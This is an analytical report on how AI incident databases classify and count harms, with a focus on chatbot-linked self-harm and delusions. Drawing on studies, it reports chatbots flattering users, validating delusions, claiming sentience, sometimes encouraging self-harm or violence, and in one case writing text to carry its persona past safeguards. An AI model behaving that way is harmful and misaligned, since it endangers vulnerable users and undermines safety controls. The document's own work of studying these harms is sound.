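A category can also grow without any change to its name or definition. Hoffmann and Frase describe an AI-operated camera at a Scottish soccer match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say the viewers were only disappointed, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress and therefore harm. CSET's annotators disagreed about intangible harms more often than tangible ones. If a more inclusive team took over from a strict one, it would record more psychological harms under the same written rule.

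Language models are also sensitive to the rule's wording. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which eight models assigned ten incidents to the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. With the original instructions, four of the eight agreed with the experts' consensus less often than expected by chance. The researchers then added five clarifications to the instructions but kept the same incidents and risk levels. With these changes, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the consensus at least as well as the two experts had agreed with each other. MIT plans to reclassify the full archive with an updated model and instructions, so some incidents will probably change category even without new information about them.

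### Editing old entries

The AIID's editors also tag each incident with the companies, systems and groups of people involved. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging or renaming these tags can alter totals "without any new external incident occurring". For example, their guide prefers "chatbot users" to "users of chatbots". If 40 incidents had the preferred tag and 25 had the other, including five that had both, merging the tags would raise the total for "chatbot users" from 40 to 60.

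The October 2026 version of the guide also added "Epistemic integrity" to the list of harmed interests, for incidents that impair people's ability to reason from reliable information. Editors apply the current rules to new incidents and to those they are actively revising, and leave broad changes to older entries for organized projects. Unless someone runs such a project, the tag will appear mostly on recent incidents, and the records will make it look as if deception by AI systems began around 2026.

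Corrections and removals also change past totals, so two people who count the same year's incidents a few months apart can get different totals. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they used the data. This lets others reproduce an analysis from an archived copy, but it doesn't make two differently edited copies comparable.

### A study of 1,331 incidents involving children

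*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the most detailed classifications of incidents that include subtle harms. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which a person under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. AIM supplied 1,143 of these, AIAAIC 141 and the AIID 47. Each report had to show that AI was materially involved and give enough detail to identify a type of harm and a failure.

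Two members of the team coded each incident independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion. They assigned up to one harm to the individual child, up to one harm to the wider population, and one "failure mode", meaning the mechanism most directly implicated. The results for harm to the individual child were:

| Category | Incidents | Largest subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 | Sexualization (316), sexual exploitation (131) |
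| Psychological | 409 | Addiction or compulsive use (79), self-harm (69), health deterioration (66) |
| Autonomy | 135 | Loss of rights or freedoms |
| Physical and health | 85 | Bodily injury |
| Privacy, identity and information security | 75 | Privacy loss |
| Six smaller categories | 40 | |
| Too little information to assign a category | 112 | |

Psychological harm therefore accounts for about a third of the incidents with a category, which is good evidence that public records contain many such harms. But the category is broad. It includes a recommendation algorithm that showed teenagers suicide content, a companion app that took up hours of a teenager's day, and children's exposure to disturbing material, so not all of the 409 incidents are cases of dependence or manipulation.

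Readers can also look for dependence in the failure modes. The researchers identified overreliance or misleading human-like design as the main failure in 146 incidents, only 49 of which also had a psychological harm code. Searching only for psychological harms would miss the other 97, and searching only for this failure mode would miss 360 of the 409 psychological harms.

A harm category can have a count of zero even when the harm occurred. The scheme has a psychological subtype called "anxiety / distress", which the researchers never used, and another called "emotional distress", which they used 36 times. They probably recorded cases of children's anxiety under "emotional distress".

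### Coding by outcome

Jiao and colleagues coded the death of the 14-year-old Character.AI user in the *Garcia* case as a physical harm to him, with the subtype "loss of life", and as damage to public health for the population. Because they allowed only one individual harm per incident, his emotional dependence on the chatbot does not appear in the psychological total.

The researchers deliberately coded the harm by its reported outcome and used the failure mode, overreliance or misleading human-like design, to record what led up to it. The dataset includes this information, but a chart of harms alone does not show it.

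Coding by outcome has advantages. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators from different backgrounds identified death more consistently than any other harm, and a single code per incident prevents one death from adding to several totals. But coding by outcome can also leave some of the most serious cases of dependence out of the psychological total. Jiao and colleagues class self-harm as psychological, so the boy's case could have counted as psychological harm if he had injured himself and survived. Because he died, it counted as physical harm.

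The study shows how hard it is to follow such a rule. Elsewhere, the researchers list the same boy's case as representative of psychological harm. They also give Amazon's Alexa telling a child to touch an electrical outlet as an example of psychological harm, but an AI toy telling a child to touch electrical components as an example of physical harm.

MIT's scale avoids the forced choice by rating every incident on all thirteen types of harm. It could record the boy's death as both a physical and a psychological harm. The totals for each type then overlap, so adding them together doesn't give the number of incidents.

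### What agreement between coders means

Agreement on 80% of incidents can be a good or a poor result for two coders. If 80% are plainly sexual deepfakes, the coders could agree on those and disagree about everything else. Researchers therefore use statistics that correct for agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If chance would make two coders disagree on 70 of 100 incidents and they disagree on 19, alpha is 1 − 19/70, or about 0.73. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, works on the same principle.

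Jiao and colleagues measured how closely their classifications of a random sample of 150 incidents agreed before they discussed their differences. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. By Krippendorff's convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, while values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. The researchers therefore treat their findings on failure modes, including the 146 cases of overreliance, as provisional.

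If the sample had the same mix of harms as the full collection, an alpha of 0.73 means that the coders initially chose different categories for roughly one incident in five. Many of these disagreements may cancel out in the totals, but another pair of coders might well move 34 incidents from the representation category to the psychological one, which would make psychological harm the largest category. Agreeing on a category through discussion doesn't show that a different team would have chosen the same one.

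High agreement between coders also doesn't prove that a label is right. Two coders who follow a rule to record the boy's death as loss of life will agree perfectly, but neither will count his dependence as a harm.

### What language models add and risk

CSET's annotators took two years to classify nearly 300 incidents. A language model can classify thousands much faster, with an explanation for each label, and can reclassify them when the categories change. For example, in their study of company filings, Allmendinger and colleagues wrote a codebook in advance and had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 9,001 incidents, with a supporting quotation and an explanation for every label. On 100 incidents, the model and a human coder agreed with a kappa of 0.92.

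A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but only 0.73 to 0.80 on whether the harm arose from the system's capabilities, its interaction with people or its wider effects on society. The second label matters more for subtle behavioral harms, which arise in the interaction. Both models come from the same company, so they may share some mistakes.

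MIT's evidence for its tracker is weaker. In the pilot study, two experts independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. Several models matched or exceeded that figure, which supports MIT's comparison of its tool with human experts, but 0.31 is a low standard. The pilot covered only ten types of harm, so it did not test the new psychological category. The researchers also improved their instructions using the same ten incidents on which they reported results. They plan a larger study with a separate set of incidents for checking.

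A model can also classify the same incident differently from one run to the next. When MIT's researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave consistent classifications 94% of the time on average, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. This random variation partly averages out over a large archive, but a systematic error doesn't, because the model repeats it in every similar case. For example, a model might classify every report that mentions a chatbot and a sad teenager as psychological harm, and its consistency would make those classifications look reliable.

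Having several models vote can reduce such errors. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models independently assigned 6,639 incidents to twenty categories or marked them out of scope. The study used their disagreements to identify ambiguous cases. It warns that its counts for AI harms, which draw on AIAAIC's news-style summaries, are based on weaker measurement than its counts for security flaws.

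Researchers can also combine models with people. For *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI risk incidents from the news, a model proposed labels, two experts reviewed them, and a third settled disputes. The two experts' kappa was 0.74, close to the level of agreement in the study of children. If both experts saw the model's labels first, though, that may explain some of their agreement.

Dividing classification into steps can also affect the results. In the version of MIT's tool that Mylius described in 2025, one step summarized the reports and identified the harms, and another rated their severity from that structured information alone. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. But if the first step omitted that a teenager had abandoned friends, the second could not take it into account. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents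 had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, with more variation in categories that depended on the wording of the reports.

### Recoding the whole archive

The obvious remedy for drift is to apply one fixed scheme to every incident, old and new. In the invented example, a coder who recoded the first year's incidents using the new label would find all 30 psychological harms, and the apparent tripling would disappear. Language models make this recoding practical, which Mylius gave as one of the main reasons for automating classification.

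A fixed classification scheme eventually has to change. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a technology-based scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". They consider it an open problem how to keep categories meaningful without revisions that break comparisons over time. Recoding the full archive after each revision largely solves this for current data, as long as researchers keep the old labels and an archived copy of the entries. They can then see how much of a change in the figures came from the new scheme, from edited entries and from new incidents. Figures others have already published will still reflect the old scheme.

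The more serious limit is that coders can classify only what the reports contain. Suppose again that 30 incidents in each year involved psychological harm, but reporters mentioned it in 10 cases in the first year and 25 in the second, perhaps because the phrase "AI psychosis" had become familiar in between. A coder who made no errors and used the same scheme in both years would count 10 and then 25, even though the number of incidents involving psychological harm had not changed.

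Recoding cannot recover facts that were never in the archive. If a 2023 article about a teenager's death did not mention that he had stopped seeing his friends, adding a category later will not reveal it. The reports also seldom come from the person harmed. Jiao and colleagues note that every incident in their collection came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and that none includes a child's own account. Court filings or interviews could fill some of the gaps, but mostly for cases that had already attracted a lawyer or a reporter.

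A classification scheme can at least show where information is missing. Jiao and colleagues left the individual harm blank in the 112 incidents where the reports did not support a category. MIT's scale, by contrast, uses "negligible" both for minor harm and for incidents with no reported harm of a given type. An incident known only from an old article that doesn't mention the user's state of mind therefore gets the same psychological rating as one where the user was reported to be barely affected. If MIT recoded the archive with a separate "not reported" rating, analysts could see whether a rise in recorded psychological harm coincided with a fall in "not reported" ratings.

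## Counting: why incident totals do not give rates or trends

Even if coders could classify every entry perfectly, the yearly totals would not show whether chatbots were becoming more harmful. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count combines how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how often the harm gets reported. As a formula:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × recording rate

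Exposure is the number of conversations, drives or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. The recording rate is the share of actual harms that end up in the database. In this invented example, a database gains 10 incidents in its first year and 20 in its second, and each row after the first gives a different reason for the increase:

| | Conversations | Harms per 10,000 conversations | Recording rate | Recorded incidents |
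|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| More use | 2 million | 1 | 10% | 20 |
| More harmful chatbots | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| More reporting | 1 million | 1 | 20% | 20 |
| All three change | 3 million | 0.5 | 13.3% | 20 |

In the last row, the risk per conversation halves, yet the count still doubles. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without "a defensible exposure denominator".

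The number of incidents can rise while the rate falls, as happened with driverless cars in the US. Companies must report certain crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, which recorded 537 crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. By those estimates, crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from one company's announcements, but mandatory reporting keeps the share of crashes that gets recorded fairly steady as long as the rule stays the same. There is no equivalent public figure for how much chatbots are used.

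### Self-harm cases in the two databases

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate how much people use chatbots from how dangerous the chatbots are, for a harm that seldom produces a visible event. They asked how many times a year a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Their unit is the conversation, so a bad reply counts even if the user ignored it.

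They began with the databases, using a language model to check whether each AIID entry matched the question and to estimate the minimum and maximum number of harms it could contain. For AIM, they also inspected the matches and removed duplicates and composite narratives.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: estimated harms in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
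| AIID: entries on individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM: distinct cases | 1 | 3 |

Depending on the row, the problem grew threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or at least 5,000-fold.

Two composite narratives account for almost all of the largest increase. One is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, whose title refers to at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm and sexualized minors. The entry relies on a single article, CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, about research by Graphika, a company that studies online networks. According to the article, the 10,000 were chatbots advertised as sexualized personas that present as minors. Graphika's *Character Flaws* puts personas that advocate eating disorders or self-harm in a separate category. The figure therefore doesn't measure eating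 disorder or self-harm chatbots, and it counts chatbots instead of conversations.

The error is understandable because, by default, the model received an entry's title, description and list of parties but not the attached article. Mengesha and colleagues compared the model with human raters, but they reported agreement only on whether entries matched the question. That check would not have caught a wrong number of harms.

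The second composite is Incident 1253 in the AI Incident Database, which covers OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. It probably accounts for most of the upper figure of 110,025. But a conversation in which a user tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts counts here as exposure, and as harm only if ChatGPT answers badly. The estimates are also weekly and worldwide and include mania and emotional dependence, whereas the question covers one kind of conversation in one country over a year.

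Counting each entry as one would avoid these inflated totals, but it would give Incident 1253 the same weight as one person's death.

AIM's total grew mainly because AIM covered the same material repeatedly. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), dated November 10, covers several lawsuits over ChatGPT and Character.AI. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), dated the following day, covers seven suits against OpenAI. Thirteen days later, OECD added another entry on lawsuits and reports about ChatGPT and mental health crises.

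Some AIM entries have no obvious number of cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (2025) combines a Texas mother's lawsuit with a report on harmful chatbots more generally. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) covers research on nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users. An analyst could count that study as one incident, 19 people or thousands of messages. The suicide it mentions may also already have its own entry.

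Excluding the composites and three reports of safety tests, the AIID has two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025. These numbers are too small to show a trend. If each of eight independent cases were equally likely to fall in either year, six or more would fall in the second year about 14% of the time. Under the procedure that Mengesha and colleagues published, analysts should also abstain if a database has fewer than three matches in either year, and the AIID has only two for 2024. They nevertheless cite the database figures as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate, which gives the figures too much weight.

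### An estimate from usage data

The main estimate does not depend on incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025) and filled in the months between.
2. They used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale this up to all chatbots, and assumed that 18% of users were American. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
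3. They assumed that 0.15% of those users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's October 2025 figure for ChatGPT.
4. They multiplied the result by the share of bad replies, which they inferred from OpenAI's tests: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

This produced about 2.4 million bad responses in 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 12 million in 2025. Total harm rose about 1.7 times, but exposure tripled, so the share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the division as 3/1.7, which would give about 1.8. The correct calculation divides the growth in harm by the growth in exposure.)

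Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern, in which more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful, "mitigating". Someone who saw only the database counts could easily have concluded that chatbots were getting worse. If the estimate is right, the threefold rise in the AIID's individual cases is the product of 3 times the exposure, 0.56 times the harm per conversation and 1.8 times the recording rate. The last number is based on only eight cases, so it is only illustrative.

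Annual totals also hide what happened within 2025. The same inputs give these approximate weekly figures:

| | Relevant conversations | Share with a bad reply | Bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 | 240,000 | 60% | 140,000 |
| December 2025 | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

On these figures, bad replies more than quadrupled by July 2025 and then fell to slightly below their starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such reversals. They say total harm was rising, which is true of the two annual totals, but their own inputs imply that it was falling by the end of 2025.

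### What the estimate assumes

The number of conversations appears in both the harm estimate and the exposure estimate, so it cancels when harm is divided by exposure. The result is the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests, averaged over the year with more weight on busier months. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on those tests.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the test cases were "adversarially selected" to provoke bad answers, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If bad replies were one-tenth as common in real conversations as in the tests, the annual totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The trend would be unaffected only if the tests exaggerated the problem equally for every model.

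Some evidence supports that assumption. Between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, the failure rate on OpenAI's automated self-harm test fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, and the company estimated that failures in real use fell by 65%. However, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two other self-harm tests on which failures fell by slightly less than half between the same versions.

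The comparison with GPT-4o, the earlier model, is less certain. The percentages Mengesha and colleagues used imply that the October version gave 87% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o. Clinicians who graded both models' answers for OpenAI found only 52% fewer. If GPT-4o answered badly 60% of the time, that smaller improvement would leave the October version at about 29% instead of 8%. That would mean about 105,000 bad replies a week in December 2025, more than three times the January 2024 level.

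The broadest assumption is that one company's figures apply to every chatbot. This matters more in the second year, because ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the period. If other companies' chatbots had kept answering badly 60% of the time while ChatGPT improved, the 2025 total would be about 5.2 million, and harm per conversation would have fallen to about 0.7 of its earlier level instead of 0.56. Companion apps could differ even more, because they tend to validate what users think. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, many of them teenagers.

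The estimate also requires that:

- the 0.15% figure held throughout both years, although OpenAI published it only in October 2025 and warned that small differences in measurement could change it significantly;
- each user with a relevant conversation had one a week;
- chatbots in early 2024 answered as badly as GPT-4o, because OpenAI published no comparable scores for earlier models;
- most people used the default model, and its answers held up in long conversations as well as in the tests;
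- a chatbot's share of web traffic matched its share of users.

Some of these affect only the totals. For example, if everyone had two relevant conversations a week in both years, harm and exposure would both double, and harm per conversation would stay the same. But if the proportion of users who discussed suicide changed between 2024 and 2025, the estimated growth in both totals would be wrong.

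### How confident the classification is

Mengesha and colleagues give their classification a 58.6% probability of being "mitigating", 31.6% "unclassifiable" and 9.8% "escalating". "Escalating" here means that harm per conversation rose along with exposure. To calculate these probabilities, they judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then used a program to draw many random values from those ranges and classify each result.

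With these inputs, the probability that harm per conversation fell is about 82%, though the 58.6% is easily mistaken for it. The probability that it rose is about 14%, and the remaining draws are too close to call. To penalize draws that point in opposite directions, the program limits the combined weight of the classified outcomes to roughly the difference between those two probabilities, 68%, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable".

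The odds are only as reliable as the ranges, which the researchers describe as rough. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the same formula would make nearly half of the total "unclassifiable". The program also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. An error in user numbers would affect both and mostly cancel, so the program overstates the uncertainty from user numbers. It may understate the uncertainty about OpenAI's tests, on which the result mainly depends.

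### Incident counts as a lower bound

An incident count gives a minimum number of harms only if every recorded harm is genuine, fits the question and appears once. Mengesha and colleagues describe database counts as a "hard lower bound" because the true number of harms cannot be smaller than the number recorded, but this is correct only under those conditions.

The AIID's 2025 harm count does not meet those conditions. It counts 10,000 chatbots rather than conversations about suicide, and the safety tests may have involved no vulnerable user. Treating the count as a minimum had little effect on the classification, because 10,014 is far below the estimate of 4 million. The same mistake could seriously distort a study of a rarer harm, where a false minimum might exceed the true total.

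The six individual cases are a much better basis for a minimum count. But because the AIID accepts allegations, they establish only that at least six cases were alleged. The number in which a chatbot contributed to harm could be lower.

Reliable minimum counts for two years do not establish a trend. If at least two cases occurred in 2024 and at least six in 2025, the true number could have risen from 100 to 1,000 or fallen from 1,000 to 100. To show growth, an analyst needs some reason to think that about the same share of cases was recorded in both years.

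### Whether a stable bias cancels

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when two periods are compared. Their argument assumes that the method of measurement stays fixed. The share of harms that gets recorded must also stay the same, which is unlikely for subtle harms. Publicity and new categories can both raise that share, and a new law can create a new source of reports.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares incidents with usage for advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, and its data include several changes of this kind. Its incident index combines AIID entries, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of OpenAI's figures came from reports under a European Union law and had no 2023 data. The index excludes a single bulk removal of shared links, which made up more than 80% of the content actions that OpenAI took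 on its own initiative in 2024. The removal resulted from a policy change, and including it would have looked like a surge in incidents.

They found that incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so incidents per unit of usage fell by more than 80% over two years. They recalculated this ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version without the AIID and the lawsuits, because of gaps in the company data.

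This consistency makes it unlikely that one odd source produced the result, but it does not rule out a bias that the sources share. If harm per use never changed, harms would grow as fast as usage, but the ratio would still fall by 80% if editors, lawyers and courts could handle only twice as many cases each year. The index also mixes different problems, including copyright disputes, so it is weak evidence about manipulation or dependence.

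A trend in recorded incidents can mislead even if the recording rate for each type of harm never changes. Suppose a database records 10% of deaths linked to chatbots but only one in 100,000 cases of lesser harm. In the first year there are 20 deaths and 100,000 lesser harms, so the database gains about three entries. In the second year there are 40 deaths and 50,000 lesser harms, so it gains four or five. The recorded total rises by about half while the actual number of harms falls by about half. An analyst could avoid this error by counting deaths separately, but the database would still contain almost no information about the lesser harms.

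### When "unclassifiable" is the right answer

Mengesha and colleagues tell analysts to abstain if the plausible range for a harm or its exposure spans more than a factor of 100, or if experts cannot agree on a range. They also abstain when they cannot tell whether the harm or the exposure is growing faster.

The researchers applied this rule to wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match. The AIID contained six cases from 2022 and between 15 and 71 from 2024, and police use of the technology was growing. But nobody had counted how many searches state and local police ran, and the documented arrests were probably a small fraction of all such arrests. The researchers could not determine whether wrongful arrests were growing faster or slower than use of the technology, so they left the question unclassified.

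Exposure to chatbots has clearly grown with the number of users, but it is currently unclear whether the typical user is becoming more or less emotionally dependent on them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, but a single estimate cannot show a trend. OpenAI also cautions that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, so a later figure of 0.30% could mean that attachment had doubled or that the company had broadened its definition.

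"Unclassifiable" describes only the direction of a trend. When a company publishes nothing, no one can show that its products are getting worse, but regulators may still have enough evidence about the level of harm to act, so the classification does not necessarily reward companies for withholding data. A favorable classification also describes only the direction, and the level of harm may still be high. In the self-harm estimate, even the most optimistic figures for December 2025 imply about 29,000 bad replies a week to Americans who had raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot.

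## What incident records and press cases can establish

One well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible, even if nobody knows how common it is. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. His doctors attributed his psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, to drugs. In excerpts from his conversations, a chatbot appears to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. The case shows that a chatbot can respond this way to a seriously ill person, but not how much difference the replies made, since the drugs might have produced the same episode without them.

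A case with a transcript can also show the order of events, the point at which a safeguard should have worked, and what the company or the authorities did afterwards. It cannot show how often similar cases occur or who is most at risk. If the first ten known victims were all men in their thirties, such men might be especially vulnerable, or they might just use chatbots more or be easier for reporters to find. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need data on chatbot users who came to no harm, and incident records leave those people out.

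Researchers have spent three years trying to get from individual cases to firmer evidence on one such harm, delusions that chatbots reinforce.

### From speculation to the press cases of 2025

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that persists despite contradicting evidence. In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial that chatbots might trigger or sustain delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he had experimented with ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for such people. In a later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, he acknowledges that this was speculation at the time.

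He attributes the risk to sycophancy, which could turn an odd thought into a conviction over many rounds of agreement.

After the 2023 editorial, users and especially their relatives wrote to Østergaard with accounts that fitted his idea, and in 2025 journalists published many more. In one, a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness believed he had met a conscious being called "Juliet" through ChatGPT, and later that the company had cut him off from her. In another, Stein-Erik Soelberg called the chatbot "Bobby" and became convinced that people around him were conspiring against him. Both stories ended in deaths, but others did not. CBS News reported that Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach in April 2025 for a sunset date with a soulmate who never came.

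Reporters got the course of these episodes largely right. They described conversations that began harmlessly and escalated, with the chatbot confirming suspicions it should have questioned. Researchers later found the same pattern in full transcripts. But the most prominent stories were about deaths, which Østergaard considers very rare. He knew of many more accounts of milder delusions.

Dolan (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that the new cases made Østergaard's hypothesis look "uncomfortably prescient". The cases made it more plausible but could not test it, because people whose delusions faded while they used a chatbot would not have made the news. Østergaard was fairly certain that he was right, but he called his own opinion "quite uninteresting" and asked for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and experiments.

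### The spread of the term "AI psychosis"

In mid-2025, news outlets began to call the phenomenon "AI psychosis". The name helped people connect scattered stories. A woman whose husband believed that ChatGPT had chosen him for a mission could now search for that phrase and find other families in the same position.

The name "AI psychosis" also suggests a diagnosis and a cause, but researchers had established neither. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses it only as a descriptive label. Morrin and other researchers analyzed reported cases and found clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that psychosis often involves, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). "Delusions" would therefore be more accurate for those cases, although the accounts may have left out symptoms that a psychiatrist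 would have asked about.

Publicly reported cases then entered the research literature. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, takes four recurring themes of chatbot-related delusions from the list of cases in Morrin's paper. If journalists prefer stories about secret missions and romances with machines, their coverage will make those themes look typical of the condition. Treating the review as independent confirmation of the original stories would count the same people twice.

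Independent evidence was slow to appear. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

### Support groups and clinical case reports

The Human Line Project, a non-profit founded in 2025, brings together people who say that AI harmed them emotionally. More than 60% of its members reportedly had no history of mental illness. Members may not be representative of everyone affected, so this figure is limited evidence that chatbots make healthy people delusional. Someone with long-standing schizophrenia is more likely to blame the illness than the chatbot, and so less likely to join. The group could therefore attract mostly people with no psychiatric history even if they were a minority of those affected.

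Clinicians can check a patient's history. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first clinical reports, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that a chatbot let her talk to her dead brother. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. Her doctors also recorded that she had been short of sleep and was taking medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), details that a news story could easily have omitted.

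She recovered but relapsed after she started using the chatbot again, according to PsyPost. In drug safety, a reaction that returns when the patient takes the drug again is stronger evidence that the drug caused it than a single reaction is. But she had also resumed her ADHD medication and again lost sleep, this time while traveling. The relapse is consistent with the chatbot having contributed, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the medication and the lost sleep. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, similarly concludes that the published evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

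### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on much longer records than the excerpts in news stories. Its logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families had. The researchers defined 28 behaviors, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot implying that it is conscious, and used a language model to check every message for them.

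The model found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbot attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. Some logs show in detail how a safeguard failed. One user asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the safeguards, and the chatbot wrote one. The user pasted it into several conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot then claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

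Complete logs also show how often a chatbot responded well, which selected excerpts can't. In 69 messages that the researchers checked by hand, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in about 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. It did much worse with the 82 messages about violence toward others, discouraging violence in about 17% of cases and encouraging it in about 33%. (The paper also gives 17% as the rate of encouragement in one place, probably by confusing the two figures.)

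Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest. The chatbot's affectionate messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have flirted more and stayed longer.

The automated counts are much less reliable than the hand-checked ones. The language model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and the researchers confirmed only 82 of them. Its agreement with human coders was moderate overall (a kappa of 0.57) but barely better than chance (0.08) on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

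The study also had no comparison group of users who came to no harm, so nobody can tell whether these 19 people received an unusual amount of flattery. Moore and colleagues classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but that category includes restating what the user has just said, which chatbots also do in ordinary conversations. The researchers also excluded logs that did not appear to show delusions, so they were bound to find delusions in every remaining log.

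Moore and colleagues recruited participants through public announcements, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some of them. Several had already appeared in prominent news stories. The study therefore has the same selection problem as the press cases. It can show that reporters described these conversations fairly, but not that the conversations are typical of users with delusions. The headline *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) is accurate about the number of messages, but 19 people is a small sample.

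### Hospital records in Denmark and the United States

Hospital records include people who never contacted a reporter or a support group. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the notes of a Danish regional psychiatric service for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Among nearly 54,000 patients, they found 38 whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for their mental health. The most common problem was delusions that had become worse or more firmly held, so psychiatrists were also seeing a harm that journalists had reported.

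The researchers acknowledged that these patients might have become worse even without a chatbot, according to PsyPost. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes covered only patients who happened to mention them. The number of such notes rose over time, but Østergaard told Neuroscience News that part of the increase was probably due to greater awareness among staff. Publicity can therefore affect hospital records too, because a doctor who has read about AI psychosis is more likely to ask about it and record the answer.

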